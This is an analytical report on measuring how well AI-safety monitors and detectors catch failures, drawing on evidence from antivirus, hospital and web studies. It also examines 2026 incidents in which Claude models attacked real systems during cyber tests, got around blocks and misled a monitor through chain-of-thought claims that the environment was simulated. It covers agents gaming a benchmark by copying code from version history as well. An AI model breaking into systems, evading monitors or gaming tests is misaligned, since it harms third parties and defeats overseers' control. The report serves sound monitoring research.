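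The choice of what to label also matters. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompts and responses from seven open-weight models and found that at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. A detector could recognise every malicious prompt in that collection and still be wrong most of the time about whether the model had done anything harmful. Existing safety classifiers reached a precision of at most 0.50 on this collection, partly because their developers had defined harm differently.

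### How far planted failures resemble natural ones

If A and B both miss the same 10 of 100 planted failures, the joint-miss rate on those failures is 10%, no matter how correlated the detectors are. Whether the rate is also 10% for natural failures depends on how the tester made the planted ones.

AuditBench includes direct evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how well auditing tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by training some models on documents that describe the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrate it. The agent's best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On those trained on conversations, its advantage over ordinary chat was much smaller, and that advantage largely disappeared after the more effective of two kinds of training against confession. Tools that read or altered activations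 also helped on some of the models trained on documents, but hardly at all on comparable models trained on conversations. A developer who had planted behaviours only through documents would have considerably overrated these tools.

Which pair looks best can depend on the mix of planted failures. AuditBench has four models for every behaviour, but natural failures won't be equally common. In the comparison above, one run of each kind did slightly better when the two behaviours were equally common. If nine in ten hidden behaviours were like deference to users, two runs with Petri's transcripts would miss 13% and one run of each kind would miss 24%. Reporting results for each kind of failure lets a developer redo this calculation for a different mix.

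Testers also tend to keep the failures they can be sure about. For its examples of models gaming a test, AutoMonitor-Bench includes only cases where two experts agreed that the model had done so. This gives reliable reference labels but leaves out ambiguous cases, which are probably harder for monitors too. Training a monitor on failures that are easy to construct also has limits. Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 153,581 examples, and it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to its training examples.

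Bug-finding tools have shown the same gap. *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries* describes a test on vulnerabilities recorded in 27 real projects, where tools that did well on synthetic bugs missed a high percentage of the real ones. Ghanem proposes comparing a checker's misses on real and planted flaws, which would measure this gap for AI monitors.

Wording alone can also reveal which constructed examples are failures. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited seven public benchmarks for detecting breaches of written rules. They judged four solvable by a model that only counted words and never saw the rule. On one of these, the word counter had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for their own activation probe. Two detectors could both do very well on such a benchmark by picking up the same telltale words, then fail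 on natural breaches that lacked them.

To remove that shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues paired two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted the right verdict. For instance, keeping someone's data for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but not a two-year one. A detector that ignores the rule must flag both cases or neither, so it raises a false alarm for every violation it catches. None of the safety classifiers or probes they tested reliably took the rule into account. One classifier received the rule and cited the correct clause more than 90% of the time, yet its verdict barely changed when they swapped that clause for a permissive one.

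Combining those detectors wouldn't remove this blind spot, because they all share it. Sadhu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning avoided it. So for failures that depend on what a rule says, a slower model that reasons through the case is likely to add more than another fast classifier.

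## Detectors run side by side on real records

Detectors may perform differently on natural failures than in tests with known or planted ones. Researchers in other fields have run several detectors over the same real records, including web pages, malicious files and hospital charts. Often nobody has a complete list of the events in these records, so misses are much harder to count than false alarms.

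### Independent false alarms, correlated misses

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the web contains text that a language model wrote or edited. The researchers ran two detectors on a sample of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. Open Pangram is a classifier trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. Binoculars needs no labelled examples, because it judges a text by how predictable it is to two language models. The researchers used Binoculars only on pages containing English.

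Nobody had labelled the sampled pages, so the researchers used dates to find false alarms. They assumed very little AI-generated text was on the web before 2022 and counted every flag on an earlier page as an error. To check the assumption, they ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of open Pangram, on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged.

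Binoculars and open Pangram, the two main detectors, had 5,278 false alarms in common on 1.77 million early English pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their false alarms were independent. Binoculars wrongly flagged about 3% of all the pages and about 3% of those open Pangram had wrongly flagged. A false alarm from one detector therefore gave almost no information about whether the other would raise one.

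Open Pangram raised false alarms most often on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, which makes shared false alarms less likely. On the 1.34 million English-only pages, detectors that were independent at each length would share about 1,500 false alarms, compared with about 1,800 if length made no difference. This effect could offset some tendency to flag the same pages within each length group, hiding it in the overall count.

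Dates can't reveal misses, because nobody knows which of the later pages contain AI text. For these, Visokay and colleagues used labelled benchmarks, where they knew that a language model had written or helped to write each text. One benchmark, RAID, supplied 2,891 AI-generated English texts. The correlations below are theirs, and the other columns follow from their counts and recalls:

| Pair on RAID | Correlation of misses | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Combined coverage |
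|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram and Binoculars | 0.27 | 7.6% | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Open Pangram and Pangram 4 | 0.43 | 3.5% | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Binoculars and Pangram 4 | 0.24 | 3.5% | 7.0% | 93.0% |

The two detectors whose false alarms were independent on real pages both missed the same 13.0% of the benchmark texts, well above the 7.6% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses hardly changed when the researchers compared texts of similar length. They conclude that text that is easy for one detector to recognise tends to be easy for the other, the same effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

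Open Pangram and Binoculars have almost the same recall on RAID, at 72.0% and 72.7%, so it is fair to compare them as partners for Pangram 4. Pangram 4 on its own misses about 12.7% of the texts. Adding Binoculars reduces that to 7.0%, but adding open Pangram reduces it only to 10.0%. Visokay and colleagues suggest that the two Pangram detectors may share training data or a detection strategy.

It would be a mistake to choose a partner by the correlation alone. The researchers also tested the detectors on AITDNA, a collection that includes 258 texts that people wrote with help from language models. There the misses of the two Pangram detectors had a correlation of 0.56, while those of open Pangram and Binoculars had a correlation of only 0.18. But Binoculars was the worse partner:

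| Added to open Pangram on AITDNA | Correlation of misses | Texts the partner catches | Unique catches by the partner | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.18 | 88 | 0 | 15 |
| Pangram 4 | 0.56 | 239 | 5 | 10 |

Open Pangram alone caught 243 of the 258 texts, including all 88 that Binoculars caught, so Binoculars, like detector C, adds nothing. Its correlation with open Pangram is low only because it misses so many texts that open Pangram catches, and 0.18 is the highest value possible with those two recalls. Pangram 4 made five unique catches and Binoculars made none, but five is too few to show how much Pangram 4 would usually add.

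Detectors with independent false alarms can still have correlated misses. In the running example, A and B share one false alarm, as independence predicts, but their misses are negatively correlated. The web detectors' false alarms are just as independent, and their misses are positively correlated. False alarms and misses can have different causes. Open Pangram's false alarms cluster on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them. Misses depend on how closely AI text resembles human writing. If AI text were rare, kappa over all the pages would be about zero even though the two detectors miss many of the same texts.

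The study's statistical model assumes that the detectors miss AI text independently, so it treats a page that both detectors pass as stronger evidence of human authorship than it is. Visokay and colleagues expect this to make the model underestimate the amount of AI text, though probably not by much. They left Pangram 4 out of the model because its misses overlap so heavily with open Pangram's that including it would count much of the same evidence twice.

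The benchmark figures may also not carry over to real pages. In the researchers' fitted model, Binoculars appeared to flag AI-generated web pages about as often as human ones. Depending on the type of page, its estimated flag rate for AI-generated pages ranged from 6 percentage points below its rate for human pages to 4 points above. A detector that weak would add few useful catches to open Pangram's on the web, even though Binoculars had a recall of almost 73% on RAID. Its false alarms could still be independent of open Pangram's, as a random detector's would be.

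### Antivirus engines on the same malware

Researchers can count how many naturally occurring malicious files detectors miss, because they can collect the files without relying on the detectors being tested. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) used 1,599 files collected over 178 days in 2008 by a network of honeypots, which are decoy systems that invite attacks and record what the attackers send. The researchers sent each file to 32 antivirus engines daily for up to 30 days through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products.

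Every file had reached a honeypot through a successful attack and ran properly on Windows, so the researchers could treat it as malicious whatever the engines reported. A file flagged by only one engine was therefore a correct detection, and a file missed by all 32 would still count as malicious. The study covered only one kind of attack and tested only the engines' signature checks, which look for known patterns in a file. It also included no harmless files, so an engine that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

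Overall, the engines missed 11.6% of their daily checks. The best one missed 0.027%, and six missed more than 10% each. Gashi and colleagues also examined all 496 possible pairs under the OR rule. Of these, 163 pairs (33%) did better than the best single engine, including 91 (18% of all pairs) that missed nothing.

The gains depended heavily on which engines were in the pair. The researchers identified 14 strong engines, which missed less than 0.6% of checks on average, and six weak ones, which missed between 23% and 98%:

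| Pair | Number of pairs | Pairs that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong engines | 91 | 46 |
| One strong and one weak | 84 | 11 |
| Two weak engines | 15 | 0 |

Fourteen of the 15 weak pairs still missed more than 10% of checks, and the remaining pair missed 9%. In some pairs, one engine missed only files that the other also missed, so adding the other engine did not reduce the number of misses.

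When two engines are strong, a perfect score is weaker evidence that they complement each other more than chance would predict. The best engine missed only one of the 1,599 files, on at most 13 days, so any partner that caught that file on those days made a perfect pair with it. Two independent engines that each missed 0.1% of checks would both miss about one check in a million. This experiment had fewer than 48,000 checks per engine, so such a pair could easily miss nothing by chance.

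The number of files also overstates how varied the test was. Of the 1,599 files, 1,054 appeared in only one attack, and the researchers could group these into 81 families by their structure. Much of this malware changes its contents each time it spreads, so several files in a family may test an engine on nearly the same thing. Even if all 1,599 files were unrelated, a pair of engines that missed none of them could still miss up to about 0.2% of such malware.

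### Larger sets and coincident misses

In a second analysis of the same data, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, looked at sets of more than two engines. They first removed the six engines that missed more than 10% of checks, because including very poor engines would make the benefit of adding another look larger. These are the results for every possible set of the remaining 26:

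| Engines in the set | Possible sets | Share of sets that missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 325 | 24.6% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52.0% |
| 4 | 14,950 | 73.5% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 86.7% |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

Every set of 15 engines caught everything because no file got past 15 engines on the same day. At least one file did get past 14, which is strong evidence that the engines did not miss independently. Each of the 26 engines missed less than 10% of checks. Even if each had missed exactly 10%, and independently, the chance of any file getting past 14 engines on the same day during the experiment would have been less than one in 200.

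The engines' misses were correlated, but a large enough set of engines always caught every file in the collection. In Chen's model of a common cause, by contrast, adding detectors can't raise coverage above a fixed limit. If a file that every engine missed had arrived, the honeypots would have revealed it, at least if it came from the kind of attack they could record.

VirusTotal may have made the results look better by passing on poorly detected files to the antivirus companies. A company could then add a signature for a file its engine had missed and improve the engine's results on later days. The sharing also makes the engines less independent, since one company can learn from files that another's engine caught. It would not help an organisation facing an attack that nobody had submitted to VirusTotal.

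The daily checks also showed that engines sometimes stopped catching a file they had caught before. One engine did this with 586 of the 1,599 files. Gashi and colleagues suggest that a company might remove a signature after finding that it caused false alarms. In one example, two engines repeatedly switched between catching and missing the same file, but both missed it on only one day. A second engine can therefore be useful even when both are able to detect the same malware, because their lapses may come at different times.

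Using several engines under the OR rule also speeds up detection. Bishop and colleagues point out that a new file then remains undetected only until the fastest company adds a signature. A single recall figure may not reflect this benefit, because two sets of engines that eventually catch every file have the same final coverage, even if one leaves its users exposed for much longer.

### Adverse events in hospitals

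Hospitals have no equivalent of the honeypot. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding adverse events in the records of 795 patients admitted to three leading US hospitals in October 2004. An adverse event is a physical injury from medical care that needs further attention or causes death. These events affected about a third of the admissions, so they are far more common than the AI failures in the running example, but counting the missed ones is just as hard.

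With the Global Trigger Tool, trained staff, usually nurses and pharmacists, first search patients' charts for signs of possible harm, such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote. They investigate each sign, and a physician has to approve the findings. Patient Safety Indicators are automated checks of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. The third method, voluntary reporting, relies on staff to report events.

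The methods found 354, 35 and 4 events respectively, and the paper gives 393 as the number found by all three combined. These are the counts by severity:

| Severity | Trigger tool | Safety indicators | Voluntary reports | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (temporary harm needing intervention) | 204 | 23 | 0 | 227 |
| F | 124 | 7 | 2 | 133 |
| G | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| H | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
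| I (death) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| All levels | 354 | 35 | 4 | 393 |

The combined total is the exact sum of the three counts at every level. If each event was counted only once, no two methods found the same event. That seems unlikely, because the trigger tool's reviewers also read the discharge codes that the safety indicators use, so the total may count some events more than once. The paper doesn't report how many events were found by two or more methods, so the safety indicators could have found anywhere from none to 35 events that the trigger tool missed.

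The main finding holds either way. If the 393 events are all different, the safety indicators and voluntary reports together missed 90% of them. If the trigger tool also found every event that those two methods found, there were only 354 different events, and the two methods missed 89%.

The uncertainty matters much more for the deaths. Each method found four. If these were eight different events, the indicators found four that the trigger tool missed, but if both methods found the same four, the indicators added none. The numbers are small, but a developer deciding whether to keep a weak detector would want to know which is true, since catching a few very serious failures that the other detector missed could justify keeping it.

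Severity is also the only evidence of which kinds of events each method missed. Voluntary reports included none of the mildest events and none at the two most severe levels. Medication, procedures and hospital infections account for 331 of the 393 events, but the paper gives the breakdown by type only for all methods combined, so we can't tell whether, for instance, the indicators detected infections well and drug problems poorly.

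Comparisons that report only totals often leave this gap. *A Narrative Review of Adverse Event Detection, Monitoring, and Prevention* in Indian hospitals, for example, notes that automated surveillance finds many events that other systems miss, but a larger total doesn't establish that. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* reports that a set of triggers detected adverse drug events at 37 times the rate of voluntary reporting. Without the overlap, we can't tell from that ratio whether the voluntary reports included any events the triggers missed.

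### Ninety per cent of which events?

The trigger tool found 354 of the 393 events that at least one of the three methods found, or 90%. Its recall could be lower, because all three methods may have missed some events. If they missed another 100, the tool would have found 354 of 493, or 72%, and the study's counts would be the same. The 90% is an upper limit on the tool's recall only if the 393 events are all different, because removing duplicates from the total would raise the share.

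Classen and colleagues acknowledge that the true number is probably higher, because studies that observe care directly find events that never reach the patient's record, and chart review cannot detect those. A later account on the patient safety website of AHRQ, the US agency that developed the safety indicators, omits this qualification and describes the 393 events as those detected by expert chart review. This wording makes a combined total from three imperfect methods look like a set of reference labels.

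The study does include a closer approximation to reference labels at one hospital. A separate team led by physicians reviewed all the available information on each sampled patient there, including financial records and medical history beyond the admission. These are the results for identifying patients with at least one adverse event:

| Method at the first hospital | Recall | Share of patients without events wrongly flagged |
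|---|---|---|
| Trigger tool | 94.9% | 0% |
| Safety indicators | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Wider set of discharge codes | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 0% |

These figures support the finding that the trigger tool was by far the best single method. It missed only 5.1% of affected patients, so the OR rule could improve on it only slightly. The safety indicators could have caught all of the patients it missed, or none. Using a wider set of discharge codes raised recall eightfold but wrongly flagged more than six times as many patients.

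Even this fuller review relied on records, so an event missing from all of them would not count as a miss for any method. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool, partly funded the study, and all of them had some connection with the institute.

Agreement between reviewers can't reveal injuries that are missing from the chart. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review in which people using the trigger tool agreed on 83% to 94% of cases, with an average kappa of 0.65. This is evidence that different reviewers would label the same chart similarly. But if nobody recorded an injury, two careful reviewers will both miss it, and the tool's agreement score will count that as a success.

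It also matters whether someone has confirmed the events that only one method found. The honeypots provided this confirmation for every malicious file. In the hospitals, physicians approved the trigger tool's findings, but it is less clear how many of the safety indicators' 35 events were real. If a third of patients had adverse events and the indicators had the error rates measured in the first hospital, about a third of the patients they flagged would have had no adverse event. Counting these false alarms as events that only the indicators found would make the indicators seem more useful than they are.

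A developer of AI systems can avoid some of these gaps by having reviewers record every monitor that flagged a confirmed failure, even if another monitor had flagged it first. The records would then show each monitor's total and the overlaps between monitors, which statisticians also need to estimate how many failures no monitor flagged. To measure false alarms, the developer could copy the web study and use records in which a failure was impossible, such as those of an agent that had no access to the files it might otherwise have deleted. Those records would give no information about misses, so the developer would also need something closer to the honeypots, such as a backup system that detects deleted files without reading the transcripts that the monitors read.

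## The monitors tested on Anthropic's cyber incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. It later ran several of its monitors on transcripts of the incidents and published enough detail to compare two measures, how often the monitors agree and how many incidents they catch between them. The comparison covers only three incidents, and Anthropic's first search missed a fourth.

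### Three searches

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden secret. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

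- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name and attacked it in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's system. It stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

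The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic's monitoring had missed the break-ins, and so had the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Sampling limits coverage however good the detector is. If detector A in the running example were run on a random tenth of the records, it would catch about six of the 100 failures instead of 60.

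The fourth incident emerged in August, while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic explained in a September assessment that its first search relied on an AI agent, partly for speed, and missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. One of these, from January 2026, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into an outside party's system. The model had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Because the first search missed the whole set, a detector that judged transcripts better would not have found the incident either.

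Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because this was a confirming cascade, Claude would not have reviewed a failure that left no sign of internet access. The made-up approval in the first section may have been such a failure. The result is also weaker evidence that few incidents remain if the searches tended to miss the same ones.

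### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic tested three kinds of monitor on the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers on its released models block activity that could be part of a cyberattack. The auto-mode classifier, from the programming tool Claude Code, checks each action before the model takes it. When it blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try something else. The offline monitor prompts Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts afterwards, and a second stage filters the flags it raises. Anthropic designed this monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also uses it to look for unusually reckless actions.

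| Incident | Cyber classifiers | Auto-mode classifier | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Caught | Caught (66% of actions blocked) | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) |
| Opus 4.7 | Caught | Caught (55% of actions blocked) | Caught (about 50% of actions in the attack flagged) |
| Research model | Caught | Missed (7% of actions blocked) | Caught, but only because the model stated the harm |

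In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. The later tests support this for the cyber classifiers, but auto mode would mostly have let the research model continue. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. Under the auto-mode instructions, the classifier should not block such exercises.

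The auto-mode classifier and the offline monitor agree on only one incident, but together they catch all three:

| Pair | Incidents with the same verdict | Kappa on the incidents | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode and offline monitor | 1 of 3 | −0.5 | 3 of 3 |
| Cyber classifiers and auto mode | 2 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Cyber classifiers and offline monitor | 2 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

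An evaluator who ranked the pairs by agreement would put the first pair last, even though it has the same combined coverage as each of the other two and is the only pair in which each monitor catches an incident that the other misses.

These results depend on what counts as catching an incident. Auto mode blocked 7% of the research model's actions, so it blocked at least one action in that run. The Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions, and flags on 1% of them would be about 19 flags. If a single flag led someone to read the whole transcript, both monitors would have caught all three incidents and agreed on every one.

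Anthropic's stricter standard makes sense for auto mode, which has to stop an attack as it happens. It is harder to justify for an offline monitor, where one upheld flag could be enough to start an investigation. However, the second stage might dismiss a few scattered flags, and counting every flag would cause more false alarms on long harmless runs, as Gao's calculation for repeated checks showed.

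Auto mode's two catches also depend on what the model does after a block. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block, but it made only simple changes and was blocked again. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue, which helps only if someone is there to answer sensibly.

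### What three incidents can establish

If a pair of monitors catches all three incidents, the 95% interval for its true coverage runs from 29% to 100%. A pair with 29% coverage would catch all three about 2.5% of the time if the incidents were independent, and 2.5% is the usual cut-off for the lower end of such an interval. For a single monitor that catches two of the three, the interval runs from 9% to 99%. A pair would have to catch about 36 incidents without a miss to raise the lower end to 90%.

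The low agreement between auto mode and the offline monitor is equally weak evidence that they complement each other. Each missed one incident, and two random misses would fall on different incidents two-thirds of the time.

Even these wide intervals assume that the incidents are independent examples of the failures the monitors might face, but all four happened in tests built by one company, Irregular. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* confirms this for the latest one. In each test, the prompt wrongly told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the secret. Counting the four Opus 4.7 runs separately would add little independent evidence, because they were largely similar attacks on the same target company.

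The shared format particularly helps the cyber classifiers. All the versions that Anthropic tested reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of the instructions, before the model had done anything wrong, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. The classifiers would not have that signal if a model invented an approval to delete a colleague's files.

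Anthropic did not report how the monitors performed on the fourth incident, which would have been another useful test of the offline monitor. In that incident, Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages. If the offline monitor tends to accept a model's own account of its actions, it might have accepted this account too.

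### Why the offline monitor missed the worst incident

The offline monitor missed only the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most concerning of the four. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought along with its actions. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

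The actions and their results contained plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed the results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The same model could recognise the evidence when it read each piece without the accumulated reasoning. A monitor that reads the transcript with that reasoning included may have a similar difficulty to the model's in recognising the evidence.

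People can make this mistake too. In July, Anthropic's investigators concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, they thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and they regretted making such strong claims based only on what the model had written. A person reading the same reasoning after the monitor might therefore not have caught what the monitor missed.

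Removing the reasoning altogether would have caused a different miss, in the research model's run. The monitor flagged none of the actions, results or user messages in that run, and caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks this may be because it is hard to tell from the actions alone that any harm occurred.

The monitor may also have caught that run by luck. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, for up to ten actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. The model could write about the harm without backing off, so the chance of catching such a run could be higher than 5.5%. But the monitor's score of two out of three is based only on the runs that happened, and a rerun could have lowered it to one out of three.

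A developer could run the same monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review anything that either version flagged. This would have caught all three incidents. Both versions use the same language model, but the difference in what they read was enough for each to catch an incident that the other missed. Anthropic doesn't give false-alarm rates for either version, so it's unclear how many false alarms running both would produce.

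### High flag rates and monitors built afterwards

The cyber classifiers have the best recall in the comparison, but Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cybersecurity tests because both flag too much. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each cyber classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers were detecting the hacking that the tests had asked the models to do.

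If the classifiers had stopped all 141,006 runs in the first search, they would have caught all six runs that made up the three incidents, but only about one flagged run in 23,500 would have contained a break-in. Anthropic does not publish the actual flag rate, but a classifier that reacts to the instructions would presumably stop most runs with similar instructions. In cybersecurity testing, its perfect score on the incidents is therefore not much more informative than that of a detector that flags everything. The same classifier could be much more useful on ordinary programming requests, where hacking is unusual.

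Anthropic has since built monitors aimed more directly at this kind of failure. They look for a model that aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. When a monitor flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that these monitors "reliably catch these behaviors", but gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

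Anthropic built the monitors in response to these incidents, so catching the incidents shows that the monitors do what their designers intended. It gives little evidence about their recall on failures the designers did not have in mind. A fairer test would use incidents discovered after the design was final, or incidents from other companies with different test environments.

### Outside reviews and a gap in the logs

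METR's investigation could provide an independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks of access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from the investigation yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 5 November report on Anthropic as separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

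METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low. Reviewers working only from a company's own document can test its arguments, but they can't establish how many incidents its monitors missed.

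Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes and evaluates the offline monitor in an appendix. It also discloses a failure that no number of monitors would have caught. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons were not working on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations on these platforms during that time, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. One internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic reached none of the monitoring systems, and Anthropic could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts.

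Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, of which 757 came from its own teams. It examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. But for 11 months, every monitor that depended on those logs had the same blind spot, even if the monitors differed in other ways. The setting and the gap in the first search for the cyber incidents were both common causes of the kind Chen modelled.

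### A search without a list of categories

Anthropic's largest search started from a known sign of trouble, internet access. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), by contrast, describes a tool for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. The tool compares groups of transcripts, such as those from different models taking the same test, and shows a reviewer which actions are unusually common in one group.

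Hodoscope first splits each transcript into individual actions. A language model describes each action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular task, and a second model converts the descriptions into numbers so that similar actions appear close together on a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, the tool then calculates:

excess = density of one group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

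A reviewer reads a few actions from the areas with a large excess and decides whether anything is wrong. The tool only directs the reviewer to those areas, so the reviewer, not the tool, is the detector.

Zhong and colleagues used it on Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from software projects and asks AI agents to rewrite it. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions that searched the projects' version history. The developers had left the original code in that history, and the model was copying it. After they removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks. The smaller drops would then amount to two tasks each and could partly be chance. The copying is not in doubt, because the reviewers could read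 it in the transcripts.

A language model with a general instruction to look for misbehaviour could easily have missed this. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using the same trick on another benchmark, SWE-bench, the model described the action as "a routine investigation step". It detected the problem only after they gave it a report explaining the exploit.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case:

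| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that agents can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with one model's version history exposed | 3 | 29 |

Only the Commit0 flaw was new. Judging by its random-order figure, a person who read a handful of MiniMax-M2.5's actions would probably have found the flaw without any special tool. Hodoscope saved much more reading on the other two tests, where the cheating was less common. Examples of a newly identified kind of failure can also improve automated detectors. Adding examples found with Hodoscope to the prompts of weaker language-model judges raised their AUROC on ImpossibleBench by up to 6.5 percentage points.

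The method needs a comparison group that behaves differently. If every model had copied from the version history equally often, the excess would have been zero and the method would have missed the flaw. The behaviour also has to be common enough to form a visible cluster, and in these tests it made up roughly 1% or more of the actions in the group. Comparing Anthropic's transcripts by the company that built each test might have drawn attention to the tests Irregular built, but the first three incidents involved only six of 141,006 runs, a far smaller share than anything Zhong and colleagues tried to find.

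## Estimating the failures that every detector missed

An evaluator who has read every record that A or B flagged has confirmed 90 failures, but doesn't know whether both detectors missed another 10 or another 1,000. The evaluator can estimate that number from the flags, from a sample of unflagged records or from planted failures. Every method relies on an assumption, and some of these assumptions are false when the detectors miss the same kinds of failures.

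### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carries marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the population. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) explains how software engineers use the same idea to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

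In the running example, A's 60 catches play the part of the marked animals. B catches 50 failures, and A also caught 20 of them, or 40%. If A did equally well on the failures that B missed, A's recall is 40%, and its 60 catches imply a total of 150 failures. The general formula is:

estimated failures = (A's catches × B's catches) / shared catches

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Shared catches | 20 | 50 |
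| Estimated failures | 150 | 60 |
| Actual failures | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated combined coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Actual combined coverage | 90% | 60% |

The estimates rank the two pairs in the wrong order. They overstate how many failures A and B both miss, because A and B tend to catch different failures. The estimate for A and C is zero missed failures, because C catches only failures that A also catches.

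The size of the error depends on the covariance of the misses, which is also the covariance of the catches:

estimate / true number = product of the recalls / (product of the recalls + covariance)

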